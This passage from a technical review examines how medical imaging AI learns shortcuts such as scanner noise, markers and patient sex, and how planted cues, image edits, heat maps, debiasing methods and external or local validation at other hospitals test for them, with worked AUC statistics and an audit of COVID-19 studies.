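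The middle rows are harder to interpret, because a system that keeps its answer after the opposite-answer swap is wrong about the new X-ray but may have misread it rather than ignored it. The difference between the last two columns equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement images. Gemma's difference of about 31 points therefore corresponds to a balanced accuracy of roughly 65%, which a mediocre reader who always looked at the image would also get. The swaps are decisive evidence that a system ignores the image when its difference is near zero, but much weaker evidence for the other systems.

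Scores depended heavily on the choice of questions. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% and beat Gemma, because it answers "yes" to 92.6% of questions about findings. On 1,400 questions split nearly evenly between present and absent findings, it scored 46.4%. In a separate comparison on 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

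Withholding the image is a cruder test than swapping it, because a missing image can change how a model behaves. With no X-ray, Gemma declined to answer any question about a finding, while Qwen kept 64.3% of its correct answers. Given a photograph of a cat instead, the three multimodal models that normally used the image either declined to answer or answered "no".

The eight systems do not include the strongest commercial models, but those have a related problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that frontier models readily describe images that nobody supplied, including signs of disease. A model given no images ranked first on a standard benchmark of chest X-ray questions. Models' scores dropped markedly when the prompt told them to guess without an image, so the wording of the prompt affects the result of a removal test.

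### Planting a cue

To remove a shortcut, researchers need some idea of where it is. When they plant one, they know exactly where it is and how often it matches the diagnosis, so they can measure how it affects training.

Boland and colleagues used 2,914 CheXpert images, half of them showing a collapsed lung. They added one of three cues to the training images with disease: faint random noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. They then tested the networks on images where the cue was equally common in sick and healthy patients, on images without it, and on X-rays from another hospital, also without it.

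| Cue in every diseased training image | AUC, cue equally common | AUC, no cue | AUC, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71–0.76 | 0.754 | 0.737 |
| Noise | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.461 |
| Fixed square | 0.533 | 0.599 | 0.548 |
| Moving square | 0.554 | 0.704 | 0.688 |

The network trained with the moving square recovered most of its accuracy once the square was gone. It had also learned signs of disease, but the square outweighed them whenever it was present. The network trained with noise had learned almost nothing but the noise. This fits the earlier finding that noise affects a network from its first layers, while squares affect it only from later ones. The results also suggest that blotting out markers may restore accuracy in a network that relies on them, but that a network that has learned a scanner's noise probably needs retraining.

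A cue that accompanies every case is extreme, so the team also varied how often the cue matched the diagnosis. They compared the network's sensitivity in patients whose cue fitted the training pattern with its sensitivity in the rest. When noise matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases, the gap was 0.94, and at 75% it was 0.45. Part of the gap comes from damage to the image, because even a network trained on clean images had a gap of 0.13 on the noisy ones.

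Müller and Berens planted an artefact closer to a real scanner difference. They trained networks to find drusen, the deposits that mark early macular degeneration, in optical coherence tomography images, which show the retina in cross-section. They filtered a narrow band of fine detail out of some images, and in training the filtering matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. An ordinary network scored 0.99 on unfiltered images but 0.74 when they reversed the pairing of filtering and diagnosis, so a hospital that tested only on unfiltered images would have missed the problem.

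Planted cues may be easier to learn than real ones, because the noise follows one simple rule and the squares all look alike, while a real scanner leaves several fainter traces that overlap with differences between patients. These experiments show how training responds to a cue of known strength, but they can't show how strong the cues in a particular hospital's archive are. A remedy that works on a square may also fail on a trace that isn't visible.

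### Adding disease to a real X-ray

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to add a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. The generator, RoentGen, was trained on X-rays and reports from the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR. The software partly covers the original image with noise, then removes the noise in steps, guided by a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". The tool adds findings but wasn't tested on removing them.

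A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 400 edited images each. They judged 93% realistic, and for six diseases they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of images. They found emphysema and lung nodules in only 76% and 70%, so the team dropped both.

The researchers then gave four existing networks normal X-rays and the same X-rays with one disease added. The networks' scores for other diseases rose too. In the foundation model ElixrB, scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs (oedema) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another foundation model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the networks use any sign of disease as evidence for every disease.

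The edits may account for some of this. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of images where the prompt had asked for a different disease, and in 92% where it had asked for oedema, so a network that raised its score for an enlarged heart was often right. The edited images had also passed through the generator and the originals had not, so the comparison mixed the effect of adding a disease with the effect of the generator's processing. Running the originals through the generator with a prompt for a normal X-ray would have separated the two. The readers also saw no real images for comparison, and no reader can rule out changes too subtle to see.

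Training on edited images did seem to help. The team compared a network trained on NIH X-rays and edited copies of them with a similar network trained on the NIH X-rays alone. The AUC rose by 3% to 19% in internal tests and by 1% to 11% for five of six diseases in external tests. The external gain is more convincing because the internal tests included MIMIC-CXR, which the generator had learned from, so its edits could pass on information about those images. The new network also picked up a bias. Each edited image had only one added disease, and the network tended to underrate a disease when another was present.

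Cooke and colleagues edited diseases in the images, not scanner traces, so their results concern a different shortcut from the one in the hospital studies. The same design would in principle work for scanners, but the generator would have to change the scanner traces without leaving any of its own, which is hard to verify.

### Heat maps as a test for shortcuts

A *heat map* colours each part of an image by its estimated influence on the score. Grad-CAM, the most common method, takes a network's last feature maps, weights each by how strongly the score depends on it, adds them up and enlarges the result. If the map highlights a metal marker, the marker is worth removing in an experiment.

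The reviewer learns much less from a saliency map that highlights the tumour than from one that highlights an area outside it. The map shows only location, and scanner noise is present in the tumour as well as around it, so a network that relied on that noise could still produce a map that looks sensible.

A map that misses the lesion isn't conclusive either. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, that classified breast ultrasound images reliably even though the patches mapped as most relevant lay outside the lesion. Maps for a convolutional network tended to highlight the lesion. Bai and colleagues attribute the transformer's result to background shortcuts. But their map measures how similar each patch's features are to the summary the network uses for its prediction, and transformers can store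 information about the whole image in background patches. They didn't black out those patches to see whether the diagnosis changed.

Most reviewers look at heat maps one image at a time. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, turned them into a statistical test called OSCAR, using the patient's sex as the suspected shortcut:

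1. Train a reference network for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and another network to predict sex.
2. Make heat maps for these two and for the network under test, divide every image into regions, and rank the regions by average heat.
3. Take each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Remove from the tested network's ranking, and from the sex network's, whatever the reference ranking can predict. Then correlate what is left.

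A high correlation means that the tested network depends on the same regions as the sex network, beyond what the diagnosis explains. The team trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 X-rays, of which only 50 broke the link between fluid and sex. The correlation was 0.91 for one type of network and 0.79 for another, and it fell towards zero as the team added more X-rays that broke the link. A probe barely distinguished the biased network from the balanced one, recovering sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the first and 0.909 from the second. This confirms that a network does not necessarily use information that can be recovered from it.

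The significance tests probably give p-values that are too low. They treat regions as interchangeable, but Grad-CAM on a standard ResNet-50 starts from a 7 × 7 grid, so each image has at most 49 separate values, however many regions it is divided into. The method also requires images that are aligned with one another.

OSCAR's main practical limit is that it requires a record of the suspected cue and enough exceptions to the cue's link with the diagnosis to train a balanced reference. Researchers who have both can compare accuracy across the combinations of diagnosis and cue without heat maps. The maps add the cue's location, which would help with a marker but less with a diffuse trace. When Achara and colleagues used the maps to attenuate the suspect regions, accuracy in the worst-off group of X-ray patients rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other.

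### Comparing remedies during training

Once a test has found a shortcut, developers have to decide how to retrain. The benchmark by Müller and Berens, some of whose X-ray results appeared earlier, compares several methods on the same data. Its dependence penalty is a form of *disentanglement*, which splits the learned features into one part for the disease and one for the confounder:

loss = prediction loss + λ × dependence between the two parts

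λ sets the weight of the penalty. The methods differ in how they measure dependence. Distance correlation measures whether patients who differ widely in one part also differ widely in the other. The mutual information method uses an extra trained network to estimate how much information one part contains about the other. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the overall distributions of the two parts.

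The table gives the AUC when the test set reverses the link between confounder and disease found in the training set, for the chest X-rays with sex as the confounder and for the retinal scans with the planted filter. It also shows how often a simple classifier could recover the confounder from the disease features, where 50% is chance.

| Training method | AUC, X-ray | AUC, retina | Sex recovered | Filter recovered | Minutes, X-ray |
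|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 84% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 80% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 76% | 19 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 65% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 77% | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 55% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 53% | 52 |
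| Mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 96% | 1 |

Rebalancing is the obvious first choice because it is simple, fast and hard to beat on the X-rays. On the retinal scans, adding distance correlation raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 and reduced its variation between training runs, which was about 0.09 with rebalancing alone. Mutual information did as well without rebalancing but took far longer to train.

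Minimising mean discrepancy makes the distributions of the parts match, but this doesn't guarantee that the parts are separated, because two copies of the same number have identical distributions and are completely dependent. The classifier recovered the filter 96% of the time. The AUC was still 0.93, the same as for adversarial training, so the networks made little use of the filter.

How much the remedies help depends on how strongly the artefact is linked to the diagnosis. For the retinal scans, they made little difference until the filter matched the diagnosis about 90% of the time. At 98%, the best remedies raised the AUC by 0.4 to 0.5. For the X-rays, several helped at match rates from 70% to 85%.

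*Distillation*, which the benchmark leaves out, trains one network to imitate another. Boland and colleagues trained a "teacher" on a fifth of their images, without any planted cue, and a "student" on the rest, with the cue added. The student was trained to match both the diagnoses and the teacher's predictions at several depths. The next table gives the sensitivity gap described above, which would ideally be zero, for a cue that matched the diagnosis 95% of the time.

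| Training method | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Group DRO (extra weight on the worst-off group) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Just Train Twice (extra weight on earlier mistakes) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| CutMix (pasting patches between images) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Distillation | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, on images without a cue | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

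Matching the teacher at several depths was essential. In the tests where the cue accompanied every case, matching only the final prediction left a gap of 0.83 for noise.

Group DRO and Just Train Twice resemble rebalancing but barely helped here. One likely reason is that the dataset is small. Five per cent of 2,914 images is fewer than 150 exceptions, few enough for a network to memorise, as happens in the linear model of Puli and colleagues. Müller and Berens, by contrast, used about 100,000 X-rays. Boland and colleagues also did not tune the comparison methods to these images.

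The comparison also favours distillation because only the teacher had clean images. In an experiment, researchers can easily supply these by setting some images aside before adding the cue. A hospital can't do this if its scanner marks every image. It would have to assemble a small set in which sick and healthy patients came from the same machines in the same proportions. That is still far less work than balancing a whole archive, and a teacher trained on only 56 skin images reduced the bias substantially.

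## Testing models at hospitals they were not trained on

Testing a model at another hospital changes the scanner, staff, patients and labels all at once, so it can expose a problem that nobody suspected, whereas planting or removing a cue tests one suspicion at a time. But if accuracy falls at the other hospital, the test doesn't show which change caused it.

### Choosing the test patients

Researchers use several designs, which differ in how much they change:

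| Design | Problems it can expose | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients at the same hospital | Overfitting to the original patients; effects of a new scanner or new referral habits | Any shortcut that the hospital's routine still supports |
| Leaving one hospital out | Reliance on cues specific to the training hospitals | Cues common to all the hospitals in the study |
| Fully independent hospitals | Reliance on the original study's protocol, labels or mix of patients | Cues common to hospitals in general |
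| The same patients scanned again elsewhere | Effects of the scanner and its settings | Effects of a different mix of patients |

Leaving one hospital out is cross-validation in which each part is all the data from one hospital. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team uses AI to enhance value of MRI in dense breasts* describes such a study at eight hospitals, in which a network had to separate breast MRI scans with a lesion from those without one. Of 9,162 breasts, 838 had a lesion (about 105 per hospital), but only 77 had a malignant one (about ten per hospital). Each hospital's results are therefore fairly informative about finding lesions but not about finding cancer.

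This design produces eight models, but the developers will probably use none of them, because they can train a ninth on all the data. The design therefore tests the training method. The retinal experiment by D'Amour and colleagues showed that each newly trained model also needs its own test.

Rescanning the same patients is rare. *External Validation of a Previously Developed Deep Learning-based Prostate Lesion Detection Algorithm* studied men who had a prostate MRI at an outside institution and then another at the researchers' own. As with the travelling volunteers, differences between patients can't explain a gap in accuracy between the two sets of scans, but tumours may have grown in the meantime, and doctors may have repeated some scans because the first was poor.

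### How far accuracy has fallen

The most cited count is in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), which covers 86 algorithms published between January 2015 and April 2021 with both internal and external results. Performance was lower in external testing for 70 of them (81%). The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 (49%), and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). No characteristic of the studies predicted the size of the drop.

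If changing hospitals made no difference, scores would rise about as often as they fell, and a split of 70 to 16 would practically never happen. But some of the drop may come from inflated internal scores, because developers who try many versions and report the best one select partly for luck, which doesn't carry over to new patients. The external test sets were also usually smaller, so many of the individual drops are imprecise estimates.

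All of those networks are now more than five years old. A later review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), covered CT and MRI studies from January 2022 to June 2025 and found a median drop in AUC of about 0.03. This is only weak evidence of progress, because just six studies met the review's criteria and only four of those reported an AUC for both tests. The review also contains errors, such as listing an MRI study of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose, as a test for prostate cancer.

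The largest fall in specificity, which Suleman and colleagues emphasise, was 24 percentage points, from 94% to 70%. It comes from one study of neck fractures, in a group of 50 patients with fractures and 50 without. Specificity rose in two of the other three studies with figures for it and fell by one percentage point in the third. The review is too small to show whether newer networks transfer better than the ones Yu and colleagues counted.

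### How many cases a test needs

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the standard error of an AUC. Write A for the AUC, m for the number of diseased patients and n for the number of healthy ones:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

Q₁ is the probability that two random diseased patients both score above one random healthy patient, and Q₂ is the probability that one diseased patient scores above two healthy ones. Hanley and McNeil approximated them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

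For an external test with 40 diseased patients, 400 healthy ones and an AUC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. The three terms in the brackets are 0.16, 39 × 0.0267 = 1.04 and 399 × 0.0711 = 28.37, which add up to 29.57. Dividing by 16,000 gives 0.00185, and the square root is 0.043. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 0.08, on either side of 0.80, so the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88.

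| Diseased | Healthy | 95% interval around an AUC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | ±0.084 |
| 40 | 4,000 | ±0.083 |
| 160 | 400 | ±0.044 |
| 114 | 1,140 | ±0.050 |
| 400 | 4,000 | ±0.027 |

Adding 3,600 healthy patients barely narrows the interval, because its width depends mostly on the 40 diseased patients. The interval that Zech and colleagues reported for Indiana is wide for the same reason, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia. A drop of 0.05 in AUC, which Yu and colleagues called modest, would be impossible to confirm with 40 cases even if the internal AUC were known exactly.

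*Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, a 2022 review of 35 studies, found none that reported calculating a sample size in advance.

Counting images instead of patients makes the results of an external test look more precise than they are. *A transformer-based deep learning algorithm for diagnosing spinal infections* used an external group of 30 patients and reported every score per CT slice. If each patient contributed 20 nearly identical slices, a formula that treats the 600 slices as independent would give a confidence interval about √20, or 4.5, times too narrow.

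### Heart, prostate and breast MRI in 2026

nnFoundation is a pair of foundation models pretrained on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, compared them with nnU-Net, a standard outlining network trained from scratch for each task. One test used heart MRI from a centre that had supplied no training outlines. The score was the overlap with experts' outlines, calculated as twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes, so 1.0 is a perfect match.

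| Network | Overlap, training centres | Overlap, held-out centre | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.877 | 0.801 | 0.076 |
| Pretrained network | 0.882 | 0.833 | 0.049 |

Pretraining cut the drop at the held-out centre by about a third. At the training centres the two networks differed by only 0.005, so a team that tested only there would have had almost no reason to prefer the pretrained one. The study held out only one centre, and some of the remaining drop may reflect experts there drawing the heart's borders differently.

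Foundation models also make it less clear which hospitals count as held out. A hospital that supplied no labelled training images may still have unlabelled scans in the pretraining collection, so developers need to check both datasets.

The largest recent external test of a diagnostic network is SCARLET-1, a study of prostate MRI. Its network, PI-CAI-2B, was trained on more than 18,000 scans from 26 cities. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports results for men from three earlier trials. The AUC was 0.86 in PRIME, a trial of men with suspected cancer. In the two screening trials, it was 0.89 in STHLM3-MRI (Stockholm) and 0.84 in IP1-PROSTAGRAM (in and around London).

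The study's protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), set agreement with the diagnosis made in routine care as the main measure because doctors rarely take a biopsy after a normal scan. About 33% of the men in PRIME, 67% in STHLM3-MRI and 59% in IP1-PROSTAGRAM therefore had no tissue result or follow-up to show whether the scan had missed a cancer. For men without a biopsy, the reference was the consensus of at least two expert radiologists. If the network and the experts both missed a tumour, the study counted that as agreement.

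The network agreed with the reference for 83.0% of men in PRIME, compared with 67.4% for an average radiologist. The comparison is indirect because, under the protocol, the radiologists' figure is an estimate based on 62 readers who had looked at 400 other scans in an earlier study. Agreement also depends on how common cancer is. If one man in ten has it, a program that never reports cancer agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time.

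Yesil (2026), in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*, reports that the AUC was below 0.80 at 28% of 25 sites and at least 0.90 at 32%. Chance could produce much the same spread, although Yesil treats it as evidence that the network's accuracy depends heavily on local equipment and technique. The 476 men in PRIME came from 18 cities, or about 26 per city. For a site with 8 men with cancer and 18 without, and a true AUC of 0.86, the Hanley–McNeil standard error is 0.09. About a quarter of such sites would score below 0.80 and a third above 0.90, even if the network worked equally well at all of them.

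The AUC was 0.88 on good scans and 0.78 on degraded ones. This image-quality result is harder to dismiss because it is based on scans from many sites.

Peter Brader and colleagues tested a breast MRI network on 158 women, 21 of whom had cancer, and it did worse than radiologists. The network had learned from 12,241 examinations to predict BI-RADS categories, which radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer. *Study Reveals Mixed Results with Deep Learning Model for Breast MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.767 for the network and 0.913 for the radiologists. The article's percentages correspond to 19 cancers found and 62 false alarms for the network, compared with 20 cancers found and 31 false alarms for the radiologists.

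With 21 cancers, the interval around 0.767 is about ±0.12, which still excludes the radiologists' score. Some of the network's weakness may come from its training labels rather than the new hospital, because it was trained to reproduce radiologists' gradings, while the external test measured whether it found cancer.

### When the ranking holds but the risks are wrong

*Calibration* is how well predicted risks match how often the disease occurs. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should have the disease. AUC doesn't measure calibration, since halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged.

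A change in the disease rate alone can spoil calibration. In the two-hospital example, when the disease rate at hospital A fell from 30% to 3%, patients with a score of 63% had a true risk of only 11%.

This error is easy to correct if the rates are known. The odds of disease before looking at the scan fell from 30/70, or 0.43, to 3/97, or 0.031, so developers can subtract a constant from every patient's logistic score z:

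new z = old z − ln(0.43 / 0.031) = old z − 2.6

The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. If a new scanner also spreads the scores out or squeezes them together, developers have to multiply z by a second constant. Estimating two constants takes far fewer patients than retraining a network, but it can't fix a ranking that has become worse.

A model can have a high AUC in external validation and still be poorly calibrated. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes a model by Zabor and colleagues for tumours of the eye, though it was not an image-based deep network. Its AUC was 0.849 internally and 0.861 in 240 patients elsewhere, but it was poorly calibrated in the second group, probably because those patients differed from the first group.

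In the prostate study, the network's AUC was higher in Stockholm than in London. Yet at a threshold chosen for high specificity, the network in Stockholm led to more than twice as many unnecessary biopsies as the original radiologists, while finding 26% more high-grade cancers. In London it cut unnecessary biopsies by 19% and found about as many cancers. The radiologists in the two trials may have differed in how readily they recommended a biopsy, so the network's calibration isn't the only possible cause. A hospital can't tell from the AUC how many extra biopsies a given threshold will lead to.

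### Why passing is not proof

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass an external test if the same shortcut works at the new hospital. Suppose a network detects only whether an X-ray came from a portable machine, and that 60% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones had portable X-rays. By the formula from the two-hospital example, its AUC is (1 + 0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.70. It will also score 0.70 at any hospital with the same two percentages, but 0.50 at one that uses portable machines for every patient.

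Some shortcuts are common to nearly all hospitals. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network that detects drains instead of the collapse itself could pass any number of external tests and still miss untreated patients. Testing at more hospitals helps only if the cue and the disease are not linked at some of them.

An external test set can also be too easy. Yu and colleagues advise caution when a model scores higher on external data, because the cause may be data leakage or unrepresentative images. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson quotes their explanation of one such case, which was that a public collection of breast ultrasound images contained "very straightforward examples". The same caution applies to an MRI model for Parkinson's disease listed in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*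 (2026), whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India.

### Why failing is not proof of a shortcut

Suppose a network finds 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones at every hospital. At a hospital where 80% of tumours are large, its overall sensitivity is 88%. At one where 30% are large, its overall sensitivity is 70.5%, even though the network and scanner are the same.

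Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, reports such a difference in a test of commercial Siemens software on 600 men. The AUC was 0.832 in men who had never had a biopsy and 0.822 in men with an earlier negative biopsy, but 0.707 in men under active surveillance, in which doctors monitor a known cancer instead of treating it. Telling a dangerous cancer from a harmless one is probably harder than telling cancer from healthy tissue. A hospital that mainly scans men under surveillance could therefore see a large drop in AUC even if the model had not learned a shortcut.

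The definition of a label also affects external results, because a hospital that uses a different cutoff is setting a different task. *Preoperative prediction of Ki-67 expression and prognosis in breast cancer* used breast CT to predict whether a tumour had a high proportion of dividing cells. Deep learning reached an external AUC of 0.630 when "high" meant 14% or more, and 0.825 when it meant 30%.

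Radiologists can read both the internal and external images to check whether the new patients are simply harder to diagnose. In *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer*, a combination of eight networks fell from an AUC of 0.953 internally to between 0.803 and 0.809 at two other hospitals. Five radiologists also fell on the same sets, from 0.919 to 0.751 and 0.670, so much of the networks' drop probably came from harder cases or poorer images. In the breast MRI study, by contrast, the radiologists still reached 0.913 on the external scans, so those scans contained plenty of information that the network didn't use.

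### Fairness corrections that did not transfer

A correction for a known shortcut can also fail at a new hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. They used six training methods, including ordinary training, resampling, Group DRO and adversarial training, to predict four labels (fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung, enlarged heart and "no finding"). They then tested the networks on five other X-ray collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

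The *fairness gap* is the difference between two groups of patients in how often a network misses disease. With ordinary training, the gap for an enlarged heart was about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap on the Boston images with little loss of AUC.

Networks with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness did not reliably carry over. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of label and patient characteristic. In five, networks with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. The correlation ranged from 0.98, for fluid and age, to −0.50, for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

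In one example, a network trained on Stanford's images misclassified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Equalising error rates at one hospital doesn't prevent such a gap at another, because the correction doesn't account for how the new hospital's images will affect each group.

Yang and colleagues found a better way to choose a network when only the original hospital's data are available. Among networks with an acceptable AUC, those whose features contained the least information about age, sex or race had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than those with the smallest gap in Boston. Luu and Tuchinov found no such benefit when they erased dataset information from frozen features. Adversarial training, which did best in the Boston experiment, instead changes the features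 while the network is still learning to detect disease.

The advantage is real on average, but the paper's p-values, one of which is about 10⁻⁹³, overstate its certainty. The team appears to have calculated them by comparing 1,000 random resamples of the results for each method, and taking more resamples makes such a p-value smaller without adding evidence. For "no finding", fairer networks, meaning those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups, tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

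### The case for testing at every hospital

If results vary this much, one good external test can't establish that a model will work at the next hospital. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that no model is ever finally validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They want researchers to run more validation studies and measure how much performance varies.

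Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, go further. They point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where hospitals will use the model. They propose that each hospital test a model before using it and repeat the test regularly:

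1. The hospital runs the model on its past patients.
2. It runs the model in *silent mode* on new patients, recording the scores without showing them to staff, and later compares them with the diagnoses.
3. Developers fine-tune the model on the data from the silent period.
4. The hospital repeats the test as its patients and equipment change.

Their argument is strongest for models that use information about how a hospital works. They write that a model that predicts readmission should not be expected to do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. The argument also applies to image networks, which are supposed to depend on the patient's body, because the hip study showed that they can infer the scanner and the department from the pixels.

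Youssef and colleagues also say that local validation can measure how staff respond to a model's output. Silent mode can't do this because staff never see the output.

A more serious objection is that a model can score well on a local test by using local shortcuts, such as recognising the machine used for the sickest patients, and fine-tuning on the hospital's data may strengthen them. Scoring each scanner separately would reveal this shortcut, but it splits an already small set of cases. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) still consider external validation important, together with tests of robustness, for estimating how a model will perform in varied settings. Testing at a hospital where the link between machine and disease is different provides evidence unavailable from a local test.

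Cost and sample size are the practical obstacles to local testing. A hospital that performs 2,000 relevant scans a year and finds disease in 5% of them would see 25 diseased patients in a quarter, which gives an interval of about ±0.11 around an AUC of 0.80. A full year of data narrows that to ±0.05, but by then the scanner software or the model may have changed. Someone also has to establish the correct diagnoses. In the prostate trials, a third to two thirds of men had no biopsy result, and a local test would have the same gap unless the hospital paid for extra biopsies or years of follow-up.

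Hospitals could partly overcome this by sharing results. Suppose tests at many hospitals show an average AUC of 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between hospitals after subtracting chance variation. Before any local test, a new hospital can expect an AUC between about 0.77 and 0.93. If the AUC measured in its first quarter is 0.70, with a standard error of 0.06, weighting the two sources by their precision gives an estimate of about 0.80. That is low enough to justify further checks but not to conclude that the model has failed. The calculation assumes that the new hospital resembles the others, so it is least reliable for a hospital with unusual patients or equipment, which most needs a local test.

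## Audits of the published studies

External testing requires another hospital's scans, but anyone can audit a published study by reading its methods. Reviewers have found many studies whose design could give a poor model a high score. In some, the healthy and sick patients differed in obvious ways unrelated to the disease. In others, the test set included patients whose scans had also been used to train the network.

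### The COVID-19 audit

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays or CT. They searched for papers and preprints that appeared between January 1 and October 3, 2020, and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
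| Search results | 2,212 |
| Duplicates removed | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Eligible on reading the full text | 319 |
| Methods documented well enough to review | 61 |

They concluded that none of the models in the 61 papers was of potential clinical use. (The journal version, published in 2021, counts 62 papers.)

The last screening step excluded papers for poor documentation rather than poor accuracy. Deep learning papers had to meet eight items from CLAIM, a checklist for AI studies in medical imaging. Papers using hand-engineered features needed at least 6 of 36 points on a radiomics quality score. Of the 215 deep learning papers that failed, 132 did not properly explain how the researchers chose the final model, and 125 did not properly explain how they prepared the images. The reviewers judged only the paper, even when public code supplied the missing details. They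 rejected several papers they considered high-quality, from journals such as *Radiology* and *Cell*, so some of the rejected models may work well.

The reviewers then rated the 61 remaining papers with PROBAST, a tool that assesses the risk of bias in four areas: participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. They found a high risk in at least one area for 54 papers and an unclear risk in at least one area for the other seven. Most deep learning papers could not have been rated low risk in every area, because the reviewers could not judge what learned features measured and so did not rate the predictors of 38 papers. The high-risk ratings are more informative, and 45 papers received one for their choice of participants.

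Hand-engineered features fared better under PROBAST. Nineteen papers received a low risk-of-bias rating for predictors because their feature formulas were fixed in advance. Fixing the formulas prevents researchers from adjusting a definition after seeing the diagnoses, but a texture formula can still respond to scanner noise.

### How researchers assembled the COVID-19 data

Of the 61 papers, 32 used public images. Sixteen took their controls from the same collection of pneumonia X-rays, often without mentioning that the patients were children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a network could separate the groups by the size and shape of the chest. Such a network would score well on an internal test, but in a clinic for adults it might label almost everyone as having COVID-19.

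Anyone could upload images to many of the public repositories, and nobody guaranteed the diagnoses. Others then merged several repositories and redistributed the results under new names. Roberts and colleagues call these collections "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one did not notice that one of its components already contained another. Such overlaps can put the same image in both the training and test sets. Thirteen papers reported external validation, but one used a test collection that included both of its training datasets.

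Many of the public images were also compressed copies without the scanner details stored in the original files, so researchers using them could not check whether a model depended on the scanner. If the COVID-19 images were more heavily compressed than the controls, texture features would pick up the difference as easily as a network would.

Datasets that hospitals collected themselves could have similar problems. Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray*, trained networks on X-rays from 500 patients at two hospitals in Lombardy, Italy. At the second hospital, 87 of 115 COVID-19 patients had been X-rayed in bed, compared with 16 of 115 controls. By the formula from the two-hospital example, classifying every bedside X-ray as COVID-19 would give an AUC of 0.81 at this hospital. The controls also came from the previous year, and their radiology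 reports mentioned no lung abnormalities.

The networks reached an AUC of 0.89 in cross-validation but 0.81 on 110 later patients at the first hospital. These patients were all X-rayed in bed, so the type of X-ray could not have helped, and the networks must have learned something else as well. The drop may come from losing the type of X-ray as a cue, from controls who were harder to tell apart from the COVID-19 patients, or partly from chance.

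### When the network has already seen the patient

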